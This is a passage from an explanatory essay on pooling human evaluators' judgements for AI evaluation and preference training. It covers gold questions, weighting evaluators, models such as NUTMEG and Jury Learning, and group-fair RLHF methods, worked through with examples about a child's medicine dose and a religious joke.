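Quizz's advertisements used traits. A campaign aimed at people interested in the topic brought in 2,866 answers, while an untargeted one with the same budget brought in 279. For medical quizzes, the advertising system found willing and knowledgeable people on health websites. Quizz then evaluated everyone who arrived by their own answers. This seems fairer than giving a group's answers less weight, although people who never saw the advertisement still missed out.

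### Who writes the gold answers

Several trusted judges checked the gold answers for Quizz beforehand. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on computer-written picture captions, wrote its own gold questions from examples that seemed clear and required workers to get at least 70% right. It revised or dropped questions that workers kept getting wrong, and added questions on which all three annotators had agreed.

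These habits help catch people who click at random, but they can distort a measure of skill. Dropping the questions that most people fail removes faulty ones, but it may also remove difficult ones that only a pharmacist would get right. Adding unanimous answers to the gold set is riskier. If 80% of the laboratory's evaluators are secular, three chosen at random will all be secular about half the time. Their shared opinion of the pilgrim joke could then become a gold answer without any religious evaluator's input. The laboratory should keep contested items out of the gold set, because a score on them would only measure agreement with whoever wrote the answers.

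For doses, two pharmacists could work out each answer separately, and a third could settle any differences. Evaluators should also be able to challenge an answer, as some *SemStyle* workers did successfully.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers can recognise and flag gold questions from a small pool, and that correct answers are often hard to obtain for crowdsourced work. Dose arithmetic avoids both problems, since the laboratory can change the child's weight or the strength of the syrup to make a new question, then calculate the answer.

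### Guarding against an unlucky start

Limiting how much weights can differ reduces the damage from a misleading test. Suppose a nurse who is right 90% of the time votes with four students who are each right 60% of the time. With equal weights, the group is right 79% of the time. With log-odds weights, the nurse's vote always decides the outcome, so the group is right 90% of the time. If no vote can count more than three times as much as another, the students can overrule the nurse only when all four agree, and the group is right 89% of the time.

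The limit therefore lowers accuracy by one point when the estimates are correct, but it prevents one evaluator from permanently overruling everyone else because of a perfect score on ten questions. The hiring score that Li and Liu studied also guards against noisy estimates, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

A limit on the ratio between evaluators' weights does little for people who disagree with the majority for good reasons. When 30% of the questions were contested, a careful minority member had 7% of the weight on a panel of five, and a three-to-one limit would raise that only to about 8%.

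Paid trial work helps people from groups that the laboratory knows little about, and prevents the kind of lock-out that Komiyama and Noda modelled. The laboratory could invite 30 people from such a group and pay each for 25 gold questions, which would cost $300 in total at the rates assumed above. It would then have a track record for each person and, if reliability varies within the group by about 15 points, an estimate of the group's average reliability with a standard error of three points.

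People's first attempts at a task can be a poor guide to how well they will do after feedback. For *VQA Therapy* (2023), a project on questions about images, researchers reviewed ten random pieces of work from each of 20 crowd workers, gave feedback and answered questions by email or video call. Twelve workers passed the first review, 18 passed the second and all 20 passed the third. Keeping only those who passed the first review would have excluded eight people who later passed. There was no comparison group, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement.

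### One answer per group

For contested items, a laboratory can drop the assumption that everyone is aiming at the same answer. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE, which infers how often each evaluator makes an effort, by giving every group its own correct answer. Their model assumes that votes arise as follows:

1. For each item $i$ and each group $k$, chance picks a true answer $T_{ik}$, with every answer equally likely.
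2. Each evaluator $j$ who judges the item either tries, with probability $\theta_j$, or doesn't.
3. An evaluator who tries gives their own group's answer. One who doesn't try picks an answer according to a personal habit $\xi_j$, such as always choosing "fine".

The computer then infers the most plausible answers and values of $\theta_j$ from the votes. Suppose two religious evaluators call the pilgrim joke demeaning, three secular ones call it fine, and everyone gives the answer they are aiming at 90% of the time. If there is a single true answer, it has a 90% probability of being "fine", and both religious evaluators look careless. If each group has its own answer, the religious group's has about a 99% probability of being "demeaning", and nobody looks careless.

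Ivey and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 150 evaluators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each of 500 items received five votes. The researchers varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and how often evaluators answered at random. On average, NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's answers, while the older methods recovered fewer as the groups disagreed more often.

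NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because some items had too few minority votes to distinguish an opinion from a mistake. It also overestimated disagreement between the groups when such disagreement was rare. The test favoured NUTMEG, because the artificial evaluators' behaviour largely matched the model's assumptions.

The results on real judgements were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained language models on the inferred answers and tested how well they predicted the votes of people who hadn't contributed to the training data. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's answers did better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's answers or the raw votes. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. The researchers think demographic groups didn't differ systematically on offensiveness in this collection.

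My main objection to NUTMEG is that it assigns each group a single opinion. If a third religious evaluator takes the joke as affectionate teasing, the model will probably mark her down as careless for disagreeing with other religious people, just as MACE would mark them down for disagreeing with the secular majority. NUTMEG would mark down many of the people who judged reclaimed slurs in the study by Chance and colleagues for the same reason. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than their model allows. They suggest grouping people by how they vote instead of by demographics, but they didn't test this.

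### Finding enough people from small groups

No statistical method can recover opinions that nobody collected. In another simulation by Ivey and colleagues, five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a minority's answers when the minority made up 30% of the evaluators, but even 15 votes were not enough when it made up 10%. If the laboratory picks five people at random from a pool with a 10% minority, 59% of its panels will have no minority member.

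Stratified recruitment fixes this by reserving a set number of places for each group. The laboratory could give two of the five places to the minority without paying for extra votes. But if it didn't also recruit more minority members, each would have to judge six times as many items as a majority member.

Reserving places for a group doesn't have to change the overall verdict. If a group makes up 40% of the panel but 10% of users, the laboratory can calculate each group's average separately, then weight it by that group's share of users. The extra places make the group's average more precise without giving the group extra influence. The laboratory still has to choose the groups, which it could define by beliefs instead of demographics.

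### Choosing the panel openly

A developer who takes a majority vote has already decided whose judgements count, usually without saying so. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, the developer has to make that decision explicitly. The system has four steps:

1. The developer fills 12 seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors.
2. A program trained on past ratings predicts how each suitable person in the data would rate a new comment.
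3. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. The median of those 100 averages becomes the verdict.

The developer can change the jury to suit the subject, such as by adding women when a comment is about women. The program can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

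Gordon and colleagues used the same toxicity ratings as the studies of demographic prediction above. An ordinary model that used no information about the rater predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90, and a model that used only people's groups had an error of 0.81. The full system also modelled each person's habits, which reduced the error to the 0.61 mentioned earlier. The ordinary model was much less accurate for Black raters (an error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the full system was almost equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62).

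The researchers then asked moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original data. They changed about 14% of the verdicts, mostly on comments the original raters had disagreed on. This shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better.

The system doesn't require developers to choose jurors fairly. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group or fill the jury with racists. The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't discuss a comment or object to the way the system represents them. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries.

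Publishing individual judgements would let anyone recalculate the verdicts with different weights. This would cost little, but it would threaten evaluators' privacy, because a full demographic profile often matches only one person. To reduce that risk, the laboratory could publish only broad demographic categories, or let approved researchers use the detailed file without copying it.

*Capturing perspectives of crowdsourced annotators in subjective learning tasks* discusses other models that predict each person's label separately. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) forms juries of AI models, chosen by their predicted reliability. These juries became less accurate at checking longer and more complex texts. Gordon and colleagues instead wanted to know whose values should count.

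Replacing a panel with an AI judge can also undo a careful choice of evaluators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a test of whether an AI judge could replace human annotators from two groups with different views. A judge that followed the larger group could pass even when it was somewhat noisier than the annotators, because it agreed with most of them. When the groups were unequal in size, a judge that represented both equally passed less often.

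### Protecting the worst-served group in training

A laboratory can keep groups' preferences separate until it trains the chatbot. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, trains a reward model for each group $u$ and looks for the chatbot $\pi$ that does best by whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]$$

Here $r_u(x,y)$ is group $u$'s score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The full version also penalizes the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point.

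This protection is weaker for small groups, because their reward models have little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before the chatbot served it nearly as well as the majority. Their alternative uses everyone's data to learn the features that the groups' preferences have in common, and each group's own data only to learn how much that group cares about each feature.

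Both methods were tested on school maths problems with artificial preferences. The majority mostly wanted short answers, the minority mostly wanted detailed explanations, and both cared somewhat about correctness. A chatbot trained on the true preferences scored 0.42 with the minority.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority's score, SharedRep-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
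| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing data helped a lot when the minority was very small and hurt slightly when it was larger. On film reviews, sharing data did better at every size tested. The models were small and a formula generated all the preferences, so real groups may behave differently.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, sorted comparisons into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. This is weak evidence because the data came from 60 simulated raters in three groups of equal size. The original single reward model was also right only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

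Separate reward models help most if the chatbot can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one system that takes a user's groups into account, even when those groups overlap. They measure how well it serves a group by its distortion:

$$\frac{\text{the group's benefit from the best fixed mix of answers}}{\text{the group's benefit from the system}}$$

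A distortion of 1 means the system does as well for the group as the best fixed mix. The researchers simulated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a method that treated everybody alike. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so learning the whole population's preferences served some groups worse than choosing at random.

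Their guarantee is weaker for small groups, since the error depends on how many people from the group take part. To reach the same precision, a study must be ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%. The system must also know each user's groups when it answers. That is harmless for coffee, but a chatbot would have to ask or guess a user's religion before discussing the joke.

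Putting the worst-served group first can also greatly reduce the benefit to other groups. Suppose one chatbot gives two groups benefits of 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives both 0.5. The max-min rule selects the second chatbot, even though one group loses 0.4 and the other gains only 0.1. *TriAlign* (2026) builds on an older idea from economics and multiplies the groups' benefits instead. The products are 0.36 and 0.25, so this rule selects the first chatbot. Multiplying still gives more weight to a gain for a badly served group than averaging does.

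Developers should report results for every group, because a single number can mislead. *APPA* (2026) reports the lowest group's score alongside the average, but that score can also be hard to interpret. In tests of methods for improving prompts, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found that one gain in the lowest score was no larger than chance would produce. In another case, a real improvement for Amharic didn't show up in the lowest score because another language now scored lowest. None of four gains for particular groups carried over to other AI models.

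Putting the same effort into each group doesn't guarantee equal results. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) adapted four models to 13 demographic groups with matched budgets, and some groups gained more than others.

### Doses

For the dose questions, the laboratory can open its test to anyone and pay each person for 25 gold questions. It can start everyone at an estimated reliability of 75%, whether or not they have a qualification. If the father and a pharmacist each get 24 of the 25 right, both will have an estimated reliability of 90% and a weight of 2.20. With the separate starting points used earlier, the same scores would have given the father a weight of 2.05 and the pharmacist 2.37.

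The laboratory can then mix new gold questions into the ordinary work, limit the largest weight to three times the smallest, and send the hardest questions to people with strong records. Someone who scores badly should get an explanation and a second paid attempt with new questions.

Inferring a separate correct dose for each group would be a mistake, because the groups share one right answer and NUTMEG tends to exaggerate rare disagreements. Training for the worst-served group would also be dangerous here. If most people in that group preferred the 7.5 ml answer, the method would favor that answer, and the child would get too little medicine.

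### The joke

The laboratory first has to decide whom the panel for the joke represents. Suppose it chooses the chatbot's users, 30% of whom are religious. It could recruit five religious and five secular evaluators, looking for different opinions within each group. It could then use a few dose questions to check that they all read carefully. Within each group, every vote would count equally.

Say four of the religious evaluators and one of the secular ones find the joke demeaning. Combined in the users' proportions, that is

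$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=38\%$$

A majority vote would therefore favour the answer that treats the joke as affectionate teasing, which most religious users would probably dislike. To give religious users the other answer, a chatbot would have to find out what they believe, and that answer would not suit the religious evaluator who likes the joke. The laboratory could instead write a third answer explaining why some pilgrims would laugh and others would feel insulted, and ask the same ten people whether they find it acceptable. This may well work, because the Malaysian evaluators in the study by Chua and colleagues often accepted more than one answer.

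The laboratory should keep all ten votes along with the verdict. If it later launches the chatbot in a country where 70% of users are religious, it could reweight the same votes and estimate that 62% of users there would find the joke demeaning. That would change the verdict, though the laboratory would still need to ask people who live there.
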